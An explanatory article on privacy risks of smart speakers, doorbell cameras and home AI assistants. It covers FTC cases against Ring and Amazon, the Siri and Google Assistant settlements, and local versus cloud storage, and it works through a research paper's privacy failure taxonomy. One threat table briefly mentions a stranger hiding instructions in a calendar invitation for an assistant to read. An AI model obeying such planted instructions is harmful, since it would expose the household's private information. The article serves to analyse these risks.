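In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Ring of letting any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos. According to the complaint, one employee spent several months viewing thousands of recordings from women's cameras in places such as bathrooms and bedrooms, and stopped only after a colleague found out. Ring later restricted access, but it couldn't determine how many other employees had done the same because it hadn't tracked who watched which videos.

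The settlement required Ring to pay $5.8 million for refunds and to control human review more tightly. Ring also had to delete videos and face embeddings from before 2018, along with anything it had made from those videos. The FTC later sent customers more than $5.6 million in 117,044 payments, or about $48 each. Ring denied breaking the law and said it had fixed the problems years before the inquiry, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon's Ring and FTC Settle Charges of Privacy Violations*.

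In a second case that year, the FTC said that Amazon gave 30,000 employees access to Alexa users' voice recordings for at least a year, and that many of those employees had no business need for the files.

Apple deliberately had people listen to some recordings from its assistant, Siri, to check how well it was working. They reviewed less than 0.2% of requests, according to Apple's *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019). They checked, among other things, whether the user had meant to wake Siri, so the sample inevitably included recordings that Siri had started by mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that contractors heard private conversations and confidential dealings in such clips.

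After the Guardian reported in 2019 that contractors were listening to Siri recordings, Apple suspended the reviews. Harding (2019) reported that Google suspended its reviews too. Apple apologised and said it would stop keeping audio by default, ask permission before using any, and let only its own employees listen. It kept the right to use transcripts to improve Siri.

Both companies later paid to end lawsuits over accidental recordings. Apple's $95 million settlement won final approval in September 2025. It covers US owners of Siri devices whose private communications reached Apple or third parties after Siri was activated by accident between September 2014 and the end of 2024 (*Lopez v. Apple, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Apple also had to confirm that it had deleted Siri recordings from before October 2019.

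*Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a judge approved the $68 million settlement on 13 October 2026. The plaintiffs said Google Assistant devices recorded people who hadn't said "Hey Google" or pressed a button, sometimes in response to sounds such as breaking glass, and that contractors received recordings. Google denies wrongdoing. About 1.49 million people filed claims. Those who bought a Google device can expect roughly $18 to $56, and those whose conversations the Assistant recorded by mistake about $2 to $10. Buyers receive more partly because the accidental recordings made a weaker case. During the litigation, the court had let only the buyers proceed as a class.

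A device that sends no recordings to its maker removes this threat. It may still start recording by mistake, but only people who can access the device can hear what it records.

### Training, advertising and deletion

Ring's staff watched customers' videos for work as well as out of curiosity. According to the FTC, the company used the videos to train algorithms, and until January 2018 it did too little to tell customers or get their consent. Its terms of service claimed a right to use recordings for "product improvement and development", but few people would take that to mean that employees could watch videos of their bedrooms.

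The FTC's main allegation about Alexa was that when users deleted their recordings, Amazon removed the files from some locations but kept transcripts elsewhere, in a form it could use to develop products. Amazon also kept some copies of location data that users had deleted from the Alexa app. It discovered the location data problem in early 2018 but, according to the complaint, didn't fully fix it until early 2022.

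The case also covered children, more than 800,000 of whom used Alexa through their own profiles. Amazon kept their recordings indefinitely by default, and the same faults affected parents' requests to delete them. The FTC considered the recordings especially valuable for training Alexa because children speak differently from adults.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* describes a court order against Amazon, which paid the penalty. The company must delete voice and location data when users ask, and must not misrepresent how it keeps or deletes them. It must also delete any child's profile left unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it. Once a customer has asked Amazon to delete data, the company can't use them to create or improve a product.

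Alexa users have continued to sue Amazon. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) discusses an Illinois case in which a judge let 1.2 million users sue together over claims that Amazon unlawfully collected biometric data from their voices. Another case, in Washington State, has gone partly in Amazon's favor. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class* (2025) reported that Alexa keeps recordings for training, and that Amazon says it discloses this.

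The plaintiffs in the Washington case against Amazon include people who live with an Alexa device that someone else registered, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). That order granted part of Amazon's request to decide the case without a trial. By May 2026, users were asking the court to restore a consumer-protection claim, and Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* reported Amazon's response that it had "clearly" and "repeatedly" disclosed what it does with data. If the court accepts that argument, reusing recordings may be lawful even though earlier surveys found that many owners don't know about it.

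The evidence on advertising is more limited. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) describes an accusation that Google used accidental recordings to target ads. Google denied wrongdoing, and the settlement did not establish whether the accusation was true.

Local storage stops both kinds of reuse if the derived data stay at home with the recordings. It doesn't help someone who objects to the analysis itself. In 2026, Virginia residents sued Google, alleging that Nest cameras scan passers-by and store their "faceprints" without consent, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*. Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data* reported a later suit alleging that the collection goes beyond faces.

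### Stolen passwords and mass breaches

Strangers also got into Ring cameras by using passwords leaked from other websites or by guessing passwords automatically until one worked. Ring suffered several such attacks in 2017 and 2018 but didn't introduce multi-factor authentication until 2019, and the FTC said it did so sloppily. Intruders reached the videos, live streams or account details of about 55,000 customers in the United States. Some spoke through the cameras, taunting children with racist slurs and threatening to hurt one family unless it paid a ransom.

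Storing the clips at home would have solved only part of this problem. A customer who wants to check the living room from work must be able to reach the camera over the internet, and anyone with her password can reach it too. The intruders could have watched live video and shouted at children even if Ring had never stored a clip. Requiring a second proof of identity at login would have protected these people better than keeping the clips on a memory card at home.

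In a mass breach, someone copies many customers' recordings from the company's servers at once. The Ring intruders instead broke into accounts one at a time, although automation let them do it tens of thousands of times. With local storage, the company has no central collection of recordings to steal. However, thousands of identical cameras can share the same software flaw, and an attacker who finds it may be able to use it on every camera that is reachable from the internet.

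### Police and footage that should have been gone

Nancy Guthrie, the mother of the American television presenter Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her Arizona home in early February 2026. Somebody had removed her Google Nest doorbell camera. According to Michigan Public's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage* (2026), the county sheriff said the camera's software had detected motion that night but there was no video, because she had no paid subscription and newer data had overwritten the footage.

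On 10 February, the FBI released video from the camera showing a masked person outside the door. Its director, Kash Patel, said investigators had recovered the video from "residual data located in backend systems". This confirmed reports that footage had survived without a subscription, but neither the FBI nor Google explained how.

CBS News' *Cybersecurity experts explain how surveillance footage of Nancy Guthrie's home was recovered* reports that Google's free plan should have deleted the footage within three to six hours. Alex Stamos, a security expert, told CBS that such a system may only mark a file for deletion. The file can then survive for days, and its data remain until the system needs the space. Another expert, Patrick Jackson, suspected that Google might keep footage longer when a camera reports tampering. Ordinary storage software could behave as Stamos described, but Jackson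 was guessing at a feature that Google has never announced.

The owner of a free account can therefore lose access to her own video even though the company may still have it and others may be able to get it from the company. Patel said the authorities had carried out lawful searches and worked with private companies. Nest's policy is to review each request, try to narrow those that are too broad, and notify users when appropriate unless the law forbids it.

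If the footage is only in the house, the police have to go to the household for it, whatever legal standard applies, and the owner will usually know that they asked. Michelle Dahl of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, was glad of anything that might help find Guthrie but alarmed that the video was recoverable. Riddle and Liedtke (2026) reported in *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie's smart camera was disconnected* that she advised people who need a camera to look for one that doesn't send its data to a cloud. If Guthrie had used a camera like that, investigators might not have had the video.

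### Theft and loss

Many doorbell cameras have too little memory to store much video, so they send it to data centres. If Guthrie's camera had kept its only copy on a memory card, whoever took the camera would have taken the evidence. A thief who steals a camera that stores video on a card can also watch recordings of the people who live there, unless the camera encrypts the footage. Storing the footage on a hub in another room helps with both problems, as long as the burglar doesn't find the hub.

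Jim Jones, who runs the digital forensics programme at George Mason University, told NPR that unplugging a camera stops new recording but leaves the old footage slightly safer, because nothing new can overwrite it.

Cloud storage protects recordings from a burglar but not from the company's own decisions. Google is closing the Nest app. Existing devices can move to its Home app, but Hawkins (2026) warned in November, in *Google Is Shutting Down The Nest App*, that some saved data won't move automatically. Customers who want to keep that data need to hear about the closure in time to act before it happens. A household that stores its own footage avoids that deadline, but it has to make its own backups, and a memory card can fail without warning.

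### Cameras that were supposed to be local

eufy's cameras are the best-documented failure of local storage, although the storage itself wasn't what failed. The cameras could keep footage at home as advertised, but they also made the uploads that Paul Moore exposed in 2022. Soon afterwards, The Verge found that anyone who had the web address of a camera's live stream could watch it from anywhere, without a password, in ordinary video software.

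The brand's owner, Anker, was slow to admit this. MacRumors (2023) reported that Anker gave The Verge unclear and often misleading answers until the publication threatened to write about the company's silence. Anker then acknowledged that the cameras had no built-in end-to-end encryption and that its web portal had shown unencrypted video. It said it had fixed the portal.

New York's attorney general confirmed much of the criticism, according to National Law Review's *New York Attorney General Secures $450,000 Settlement Over eufy Home Security Camera* (2025). Investigators found that outsiders could work out some of the stream addresses without getting them from a user, and that the companies had done too little testing to notice. Three distributors paid $450,000 in total and agreed to improve encryption, bring in outside security testers and run regular penetration tests, in which experts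 try to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

A customer could hardly have learned any of this from the box. A Mozilla Foundation reviewer tested a current eufy model, the Indoor Cam S350, by watching its network traffic. Even in privacy mode, the camera kept contacting Amazon-hosted servers, though it didn't seem to send them video or audio. It also looked up Facebook's internet address for no obvious reason.

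The reviewer concluded that the S350 can work without the cloud after setup, but the owner has to store video on a memory card or a home storage drive and choose text-only alerts. Ideally, the owner would also put the camera on a separate network and block its internet access at the router. Few people will do all that for one camera. Blocking internet access would presumably also stop remote viewing and security updates.

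Missing updates matter because people can still attack a local device. The companies Resideo and ADI agreed to pay $400,000 and stop selling Dahua and Hikvision cameras in Nebraska, KLIN reported. The attorney general had accused them of deceptive marketing. The products allegedly had backdoors and other flaws that could give outsiders access to live or recorded audio and video. If such a flaw exposes recordings, keeping them on the device doesn't protect them.

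A robot vacuum with a camera poses a further risk because someone who takes it over may be able to drive it to another room. Deleting all its recordings every night wouldn't prevent that.

Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 papers on attacks and defences for AI that runs on a device. They argue that running the model locally reduces exposure to network attacks and leaves the device itself as the main target. Half of the defences protect intellectual property, mainly by stopping people from copying the company's model, though only about a quarter of the attack papers concern it. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, which trick a model with specially prepared inputs, but no defence paper addressed them. "Secure on-device AI" can therefore refer to protecting the company's model from its customers.

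### Why local processing isn't enough

In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) argue that an assistant can reveal a secret even if it runs entirely inside the house. They are writing about the assistants that Apple, Google and Microsoft are building into phones and computers. Both researchers work at Google.

Running a model locally determines only where the computation happens. An assistant also chooses which messages and calendar entries to consult, keeps summaries and conclusions, and sends messages or places orders. It may pass a difficult request to a server, and an update can change any of this. Information can reach the wrong person at each of these steps, even if the model stays on the device.

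Chung and Badhe accept that local processing reduces the amount of data that routinely leaves the home, but they argue that it is insufficient. Their case is strongest for assistants that store information and act on it, and much weaker for a speaker that recognizes commands such as "lights off" and stores nothing.

They describe six ways privacy can fail, which apply readily to a household assistant with a long memory. Suppose a family's assistant runs on a home hub, remembers what everyone tells it, and keeps no data in the cloud. The mother, Anna, has told it that she is looking for a new job.

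| Failure | What happens | In Anna's home |
|---|---|---|
| Access expansion | An app or the assistant uses sources that the task doesn't justify | A meal-planning app asks for dinner ideas, and the assistant consults Anna's medical appointments |
| Context assembly and collapse | Information from one part of life affects another | Her son asks when she will be free, and the assistant mentions a job interview |
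| Inference amplification | The assistant works out a sensitive fact that no source stated | It concludes from her shopping and appointments that she is pregnant |
| Persistence and secondary use | Data remain available after the original task | Anna deletes a conversation, but a summary stays in the assistant's memory |
| Actionable disclosure | An action passes on information from the wrong context | The assistant books a babysitter and gives the interview as the reason |
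| Governance drift | Sources, storage or destinations change after someone has reviewed them | An update starts sending difficult questions to a server |

The first four could happen even with the hub disconnected from the internet. The fourth resembles what the FTC accused Amazon of doing with transcripts, and it could happen just as easily on a hub with a badly designed delete button.

Chung and Badhe also sort the people and software that might get at the data into seven classes. In Anna's home, they would look like this:

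| Who has access | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone who writes content that the assistant reads | A stranger who hides instructions in a calendar invitation |
| An app with ordinary permissions | The meal planner |
| A service that receives a request | The supermarket that gets the grocery order |
| Another user of the same device | Anna's partner or son |
| An administrator, repairer or forensic examiner | Whoever set up the hub, or a police laboratory |
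| An operator of fallback servers or diagnostics | The maker, if the hub sends it hard questions or error reports |
| Malicious software on the device | A program that has infected the hub |

Keeping everything local shuts out the fallback operator but does not by itself stop the other six classes. A safeguard against one class may fail against a stronger one. For example, the hub might keep Anna's son out of her account but let a repair shop copy everything. Chung and Badhe point out that journalists, doctors and lawyers may have to give others access to data stored on their own devices, so other people may still obtain a confidential conversation that never left the house.

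They exclude makers that deliberately steal data, because a company that controls the operating system could ship a hostile update and forge the evidence. Excluding this threat makes the problem manageable, but this threat is what worried the sceptics who were shown TikTok's on-phone face analysis.

### Partners and relatives

People who share a home seldom need to break into a device to see its data. Chung and Badhe warn that on shared devices, including those of abuse survivors, "authorized co-users" may search the assistant's history. Encryption and a strong password don't stop someone who has permission to read the data or knows the password.

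They distinguish between people with separate accounts and people who share an unlocked session. A kitchen speaker is closer to a shared session, since it may answer anyone who talks to it. If Anna's partner can ask it what she has been talking about lately, it can answer from memory, and he doesn't have to search through months of recordings. Improving the assistant's memory makes it more helpful to Anna but also lets her partner learn more about her.

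Moving the data from the cloud to the home can make it easier for a partner to get at it. The hub and its memory card are within the partner's reach all day, and the person who installed the system may control everyone's accounts. A well-designed hub could encrypt each person's history separately. Chung and Badhe note that the right to manage a device needn't include the right to read what is on it.

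On the other hand, a former partner who still knows the password can open a cloud account from another city. If the hub can't be reached from outside, he would have to come back to the house. Local storage might therefore be safer than the cloud for someone who has separated from an abusive partner, but more dangerous for someone who still lives with one. Chung and Badhe didn't study users, so they have no figures on how often either happens.

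### Auditing promises on paper

Chung and Badhe turned their argument into an audit and applied it to public documents about four features. Apple's Foundation Models and Android's AICore let apps use AI models on a device. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs on protected servers, and Microsoft's Recall saves searchable snapshots of a computer's screen.

They scored each feature from 0 to 3 in five areas: how much data it uses, how well it separates contexts, what it keeps, how it handles outside actions and servers, and who is accountable for it. A feature can score no higher than 1 if the company only asserts that a safeguard exists. A 3 requires thorough tests, including tests after updates, and a 0 requires evidence that a safeguard is missing. If the documents don't give enough evidence to choose a score, the feature is marked "undetermined" in that area.

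Of the 20 scores, 11 were 1, three were 2 and six were undetermined. All four features were undetermined on outside actions and servers, mostly because the documents didn't establish when and how users would learn that data was being sent elsewhere. On retention, Apple's cloud service, Private Cloud Compute, scored 2 because Apple specifies that the servers don't keep requests. Its on-device model scored 1 because the feature keeps a transcript without detailed deletion rules. That doesn't make the cloud safer overall, and Chung and Badhe warn against using the scores as a ranking. Recall, which is designed to keep a record of the user's screen, received the same five scores as Private Cloud Compute, which is designed not to keep requests.

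The audit is good at exposing gaps in a company's promises, but it can't establish whether the company keeps them, because Chung and Badhe didn't test any of the products. Under their rules, eufy's promise of local storage would have scored no more than 1. That score is suitably cautious, but someone had to observe the cameras to discover the uploads, because eufy's documents didn't reveal them.

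They do propose practical tests. In one, which is so far only a proposal, an auditor plants a piece of information, deletes it, and then looks for it everywhere it might survive, including summaries, embeddings and logs. Such a test could have caught Amazon's leftover transcripts, and it is even more important for a household assistant with a long memory.

The scores warrant caution. One of the researchers and a Google colleague scored the features separately and agreed on 19 of 20 items, but 12 of those were in areas where every feature got the same result, so the agreement is weak evidence of reliability. The researchers were also assessing their employer's product alongside its rivals'. The two scorers' only disagreement was about the Google feature, and they settled on the more cautious score. None of the four features is a home AI device, so applying the results to speakers and cameras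 is an extrapolation.

### The threats compared

This table compares a device that stores everything at home and uploads nothing with one that uses ordinary company servers. Specially protected servers would change several of the answers.

| Threat | Effect of local storage | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff and contractors | Removes it | Previews, transcripts and error reports must stay at home too |
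| Reuse for training or advertising | Removes it | Derived data must stay at home too |
| Mass breach | Reduces it | There is no central collection, but identical devices may share a flaw |
| Police demands | Reduces it | The company has no copy to hand over, but police may still obtain the device |
| Stolen passwords | Reduces it slightly, or leaves it alone | An intruder can still use any remote access the owner has |
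| Remote intrusion into the device | Leaves it alone | Worse if the device stops getting security updates |
| Unwanted recording of visitors and passers-by | Leaves it alone | The device senses them wherever it stores the result |
| Other members of the household | Leaves it alone or worsens it | Separate encrypted accounts help; someone who has moved out may lose access |
| Theft of the device | Worsens it | Encryption protects the contents, and a copy elsewhere preserves them |
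| Loss of the data | Worsens it without a backup | The household no longer depends on the company keeping its service running |

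## How much can a home device do without the cloud?

By late 2026, devices in a home can handle most of a voice assistant's routine work without the cloud. Speakers can detect wake words themselves, a small hub can transcribe speech and switch on the lights, and a laptop can answer most simple questions. The speakers most people own do much less because they have too little memory for a general language model and their makers have chosen to do most of the work on servers. Amazon removed local speech processing from Echo models that were capable of it.

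### Recognising sounds and speech

Detecting a wake word is the easiest of an assistant's tasks, because the program only has to tell one word from everything else. Every Echo does it on the device. Amazon then checks again in the cloud, which suggests that the small detector makes mistakes that bigger software can catch. Without that second check, a maker would have to accept more false wakes or use a stricter detector that would miss more real requests.

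Small devices can recognise other sounds too. Apple says the Apple Watch Series 12 detects sirens, alarms and doorbells without using a server, even when the owner's iPhone is not nearby.

Turning a whole sentence into text takes more computing power, but it no longer needs a server either. *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)* (2026) describes a voice assistant that runs entirely on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. The assistant combines speech recognition, a compressed language model and a synthetic voice.

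Even if all this fits on a small computer, it may not work well in a kitchen, where someone may call out from across the room while the television is on. LUMO's developers point out that studies of such systems have often given too little attention to delay, heat and power use. Speaker makers are working on the noise problem. The Echo Dot that went on sale in October 2026 for $99.99 has an AI accelerator, a part of the chip designed to run AI models. Amazon uses it to filter out background noise and detect conversation more accurately (Amazon, 2026).

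### Controlling lights, locks and thermostats

Device control suits a small model because the task is to identify which device the person means and what the device should do. This doesn't require knowledge of history or the ability to write well.

*Trail* (2026) presents a local system that splits each command into several small decisions, each with a fixed type of answer. In one deliberately difficult test, with unfamiliar homes, new vocabulary and requests that left out information, Trail got 85.3% of requests exactly right, with a median delay of 0.17 seconds. A faster system, VCU-LLM, took 0.09 seconds but got only 50.5% right. Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model trained further for the task, took 3.8 times as long as Trail, or about 0.64 seconds, a delay few people would mind when turning on a light.

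Accuracy is more of a problem. Trail got about one in seven of the difficult requests wrong. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) tested another assistant built on small local models, which got 86.7% of direct commands right and so also failed about one time in seven. The two tests used different commands, so the results don't show which assistant is more accurate, but neither is accurate enough for a front door lock.

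A hub can make such errors less harmful by checking the model's output with ordinary software. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that performance depends on the whole system, not just the model. The system also needs a list of devices, their current state, a memory and a program that checks each action against fixed rules. For example, the program could reject a command for a lamp that doesn't exist, or ask for confirmation before unlocking a door.

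A local assistant can be slower than a cloud one. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) reports that assistants using cloud models took about 5 seconds on average to turn a command into a plan of action. The paper's own local system, HomeLLaMA, took slightly longer, though its delays varied less. Wang and colleagues list lower delay among the advantages of on-device AI, because the data doesn't have to travel to a server and back. But a slow home computer can add more delay than avoiding that trip saves.

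### Answering questions

The best evidence on open conversation comes from laptops. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested more than 20 local language models on a million questions that people had asked chatbots. Local models answered 88.7% of them successfully, though accuracy varied by subject.

A household should expect less from a speaker, because the study was about computers as powerful as a laptop, and a household would probably run only one of the models. The study also didn't test follow-up questions, which people often ask an assistant. People may notice a poor answer more when they can't skim it on a screen.

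Very small models also fail in ways that larger ones rarely do. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes five days spent adding language models to a word game for Android phones. Oliveira wanted the model to invent complete puzzles, but the models he tried produced words of the wrong length, switched to English when asked for another language, and gave answers in a format the game couldn't read. Quality could also drop after only three answers in one session. In the final version, the game chose words from a prepared list and the model wrote three short hints. If the model failed, the game used a simple substitute.

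One developer's game is a narrow test, but the same difficulty arises in a home assistant, whose model must always produce instructions that a thermostat can read. Oliveira's solution was to give the model as little to do as possible, which resembles Trail's small decisions.

Some requests need the internet even when the model runs on the device. A local model can understand a question about tomorrow's weather, but it still has to get the forecast from a weather service, which will see which town the household asked about.

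### How much memory does a model need?

A language model has to fit in a device's working memory to run at a useful speed. Its size depends on its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 4 bits, needs 32 billion bits, or 4 gigabytes (GB). The same model would need 16 GB if each weight were stored in 16 bits. Reducing the number of bits is called quantisation, and it usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

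The model also needs memory for the conversation. For every token (a word or part of a word), it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each layer stores two sets of 1,024 numbers for each token, at 2 bytes per number:

2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

A conversation of 8,000 tokens, roughly 6,000 English words or 40 minutes of continuous speech, takes about 1 GB of memory. At 32,000 tokens, or 2 hours 40 minutes of speech, it takes 4.2 GB, slightly more than the model itself.

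Ordinary speakers have little memory, which limits what they can do without the cloud. The Echo Spot has 1 GB, according to *Amazon Echo Spot Teardown*, and so does Apple's second-generation HomePod, according to Electronics360. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Amazon Echo Show 8 3rd Gen* lists 2 GB for that smart display. A Raspberry Pi 4, which could serve as a home hub, has up to 8 GB.

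| Device | Memory | Model alone (4 GB) | Model and 40 minutes of talk (5 GB) | Model and 2 hours 40 minutes of talk (8.2 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Spot or second-generation HomePod | 1 GB | No | No | No |
| Third-generation Echo Show 8 | 2 GB | No | No | No |
| Raspberry Pi 4, largest version | 8 GB | Yes | Yes | No |
| Desktop computer with 16 GB | 16 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The operating system and speech recognition need memory as well, so the real limits are tighter. Oliveira's game needs a phone with at least 8 GB of memory to run Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model that takes up 2.6 GB. The smaller Qwen3 0.6B takes up 614 megabytes (MB) and needs a phone with at least 2 GB. It might just fit on the Echo Show 8, but it broke Oliveira's format rules more often.

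A model that fits in memory may still be too slow. To produce each token, the computer has to read all the model's weights from memory. A Raspberry Pi 4 can read at most about 12.8 GB a second, which limits a 4 GB model to about three tokens a second. That is close to the speed of normal speech, but the actual speed is lower because the processor also has to do the calculations. A graphics card that reads 360 GB a second could run the same model at up to 90 tokens a second.

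A desktop computer is therefore the most practical place for an 8-billion-parameter model at home, though few people want to leave one running all day to answer an occasional question. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured the power use of 18 open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on consumer hardware, choosing mainly models that needed no more than 8 GiB (about 8.6 GB). Some have an optional reasoning mode, which improves the answers but uses more time and energy.

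### Remembering the household

A home device can easily store a long memory. If a family says 20,000 words a day at home, a full transcript takes about 120 KB a day, or 44 MB a year. An Echo Spot has 8 GB of permanent storage, so even with the system software installed, it could probably hold decades of family conversation as text.

Using that memory is harder. A model can't reread a year of transcripts before every answer, so the assistant has to find the few passages that matter or keep a shorter record of what it has learned. Even rereading recent conversation slows a model down. In the Trail tests, giving Qwen3.5-4B the full conversation history raised its median delay by about 50%, from 0.49 to 0.73 seconds. Trail's own memory system added 25%, from 0.17 to 0.22 seconds.

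AdaHome learns a household's preferences from its feedback, without retraining the model or adding a list of preferences to every request. Its actions matched what it had learned 88% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a system that added preferences to each request. A small local model can therefore learn that "make it cosy" means dim lights and 21 degrees. Neither test covered an assistant used by a family for years, which would also have to detect changes in their preferences.

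### Recognising events on video

Cameras can detect people, animals and vehicles without the cloud because the model only has to choose from a short list of categories. Apple's HomeKit Secure Video does this on a home hub. Frigate, an open-source program, does it on the owner's computer and stores the footage there. A dedicated chip needs little power for this. Wang and colleagues list a Google object-detection board that uses 2 to 4 watts, less than many light bulbs.

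It's harder to describe in a sentence what the dog is doing, or to find every visit by the dog walker in a month of footage, because these tasks need a model that handles both images and language. Such a model runs into the same memory limits as conversation. Amazon's new Echo Studio with Home Camera can explain the rules of a board game when someone holds up the box, which requires the model to have information about the game as well as recognise it.

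Someone who only wants alerts such as "person at the front door" gives up little by choosing a local camera, but asking questions about the footage requires a more powerful computer at home or a cloud service.

### Amazon's withdrawn option

Amazon moved work from the home to the cloud when it ended its "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" option. On 14 March 2025, it emailed customers using the option to say that the option would stop working on 28 March, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. Amazon said its new generative AI features needed the cloud. If customers did nothing, Amazon would switch them to "Don't save recordings", Gizmodo's *Amazon will listen to all your voice recordings if you use Alexa* reported.

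Reports listed the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15 as the three models with the option. Help text quoted in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature* lists the full-size fourth-generation Echo instead of the Dot, and says that several other Echo and Echo Dot models could use the option if they were on the same home network as one of the three. This means a more powerful Echo in the kitchen could process audio from a cheap speaker in the bedroom.

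The option probably never made Alexa fully local. TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices* says that the Echo turned speech into text and sent the text to Amazon. That article is a weak source because it's an AI-written summary of a podcast, though a person checked it. But the blog post also compares the option to Siri on the iPhone, which it says sends Apple only transcripts. If this is right, Amazon already knew what these customers were asking Alexa for. The option kept the audio at home, including their voices and any background sound.

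It also didn't work with live translation, automatic switching between languages or a feature that helps children read aloud. Alexa Guard, which listens for sounds such as breaking glass, sent audio to the cloud.

Jackson (2025) reported in *Do You Hear What I Hear?* that switching Alexa to "Don't save recordings" would also delete the customer's saved recordings and turn off voice ID, which tells members of a household apart. Without voice ID, Alexa can't use a person's voice to choose their music or find their reminders. Customers who wanted voice ID back had to let Amazon save their recordings.

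In October 2026, Amazon still let Alexa customers choose how long it kept their recordings, but the audio still went to the cloud first with every option.

### Were Amazon's reasons technical or commercial?

Amazon's technical explanation is true of Alexa+ as a whole. The assistant uses several large language models, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude, and an Echo Show 8 couldn't hold even a much smaller one. But the withdrawn option didn't require a large model at home. Alexa+ could have worked from text if the Echo only transcribed the speech. Local Voice Control handles commands for lights offline, which is further evidence that the simplest requests don't need the cloud.

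Amazon still has engineering reasons to want the audio. A server with more computing power may understand unclear speech better, and Amazon recognises voices in the cloud. To keep the option, Amazon would have had to maintain a second version of Alexa, with fewer features, for the tiny share of customers who used it.

Amazon also had commercial reasons to change Alexa. Its devices business reportedly lost $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. A few months after the option ended, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that advertising in Alexa+ conversations could become "a lever to drive revenue", according to Thurrott's *Amazon May Introduce Ads in Conversations With Alexa+* (2025).

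Ads arrived in Alexa conversations in June 2026. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes a customer who asks an Echo Show for dinner ideas, sees an ad for Papa Johns and orders a pizza without leaving the conversation. Alexa suggests toppings based on the customer's earlier conversations. Amazon is trying something similar with Bee, its wearable AI device. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s new AI devices can listen to conversations*, reported that Bee can turn products people mention in conversation into shopping suggestions, if they opt in and pay for a subscription.

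None of this proves that Amazon ended the option in order to make money from the recordings. Jackson inferred that it wanted more voice data for training AI, but the change was a poor way to get it, because it affected very few customers and Amazon put them on a setting that deletes the audio after processing. Amazon could have targeted the pizza ad using only the text of what the customer said.

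More likely, Amazon was rebuilding Alexa around the cloud and didn't want to spend money on a local version that few people used. People with old speakers lost the local option even if they had no interest in Alexa+.

The technical argument has become weaker since then. Amazon said its 2025 Echo models had chips with an accelerator "designed to run AI edge models of the future", meaning models that run on the device. The cheaper Echo Dot followed in 2026. Amazon has described how the chips improve conversation detection, but it hasn't brought back local transcription.

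### Running a home hub yourself

People who want a local assistant can build one with Home Assistant, an open-source program that runs on a small computer at home and controls devices from many manufacturers. Its voice system has separate parts for detecting the wake word, recognizing speech, understanding the command and speaking the reply. The owner can run every part at home or use a cloud service for some of them. The system doesn't need a language model if it only has to handle a fixed set of commands.

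A language model lets people phrase their requests more freely. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* describes a project in which a single local model works out the command for Home Assistant and writes the spoken reply. The project showed that this was feasible but found a trade-off between the model's speed and how heavily it was compressed.

The owner of a local hub has to maintain it and work out why a device, such as a lamp, has stopped responding. Some devices work only through their maker's servers. A local hub can still control them over the internet, but the maker will know when they are turned on. If the hub's software is open source, experts can check what it does with the data, but most owners will have to trust that someone has.

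### Sending only the hard requests out

A hybrid system answers what it can with a local model and sends the rest to a larger model in the cloud, which could keep most requests at home. If a household asks 40 questions a day and the local model can answer 88.7% of them, 4 or 5 a day would go to the cloud, or about 136 a month.

The system has to decide which questions to send to the cloud, though, and a small model doesn't always detect when its answer is wrong. People get bad answers if the system sends too few questions and lose some of the privacy benefit if it sends too many. The difficult questions may also be the most sensitive. The device can handle "Turn off the lights" at home, but a long question about a child's symptoms or a divorce is more likely to need the better model in the cloud.

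People can decide for themselves when to send data to the cloud. An Apple Watch feature called Live Rewind shows the wearer the last 15 seconds of conversation as text and does all the speech recognition on the watch and iPhone. If the wearer asks Siri about the text, it goes to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. A home assistant could offer a similar choice by asking, "Shall I send this to the cloud?" The question would be clear, but hearing it several times a day would be annoying, and many people would probably choose "always allow".

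Another approach is to remove names and other details from a question before sending it to the cloud. This works for a question about how to roast a chicken, but less well when the details make the question difficult, as with a particular person's combination of medicines.

### Training on data that stays at home

Federated learning lets a company improve a model without collecting users' recordings. The company sends its current model to many devices. Each device trains its copy on local data and sends back only the changes to the weights. The company averages the changes, updates the model and starts again. Google has used the method to improve how phones detect "Hey Google".

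Federated learning doesn't help a speaker answer questions beyond its model's ability, and training a model on the device takes more memory than running it. If training changed all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, each device would also have to send 16 GB of changes in every round, at 16 bits per weight. Federated learning therefore works better for small models, such as wake-word detectors, or for training a small add-on to a large model.

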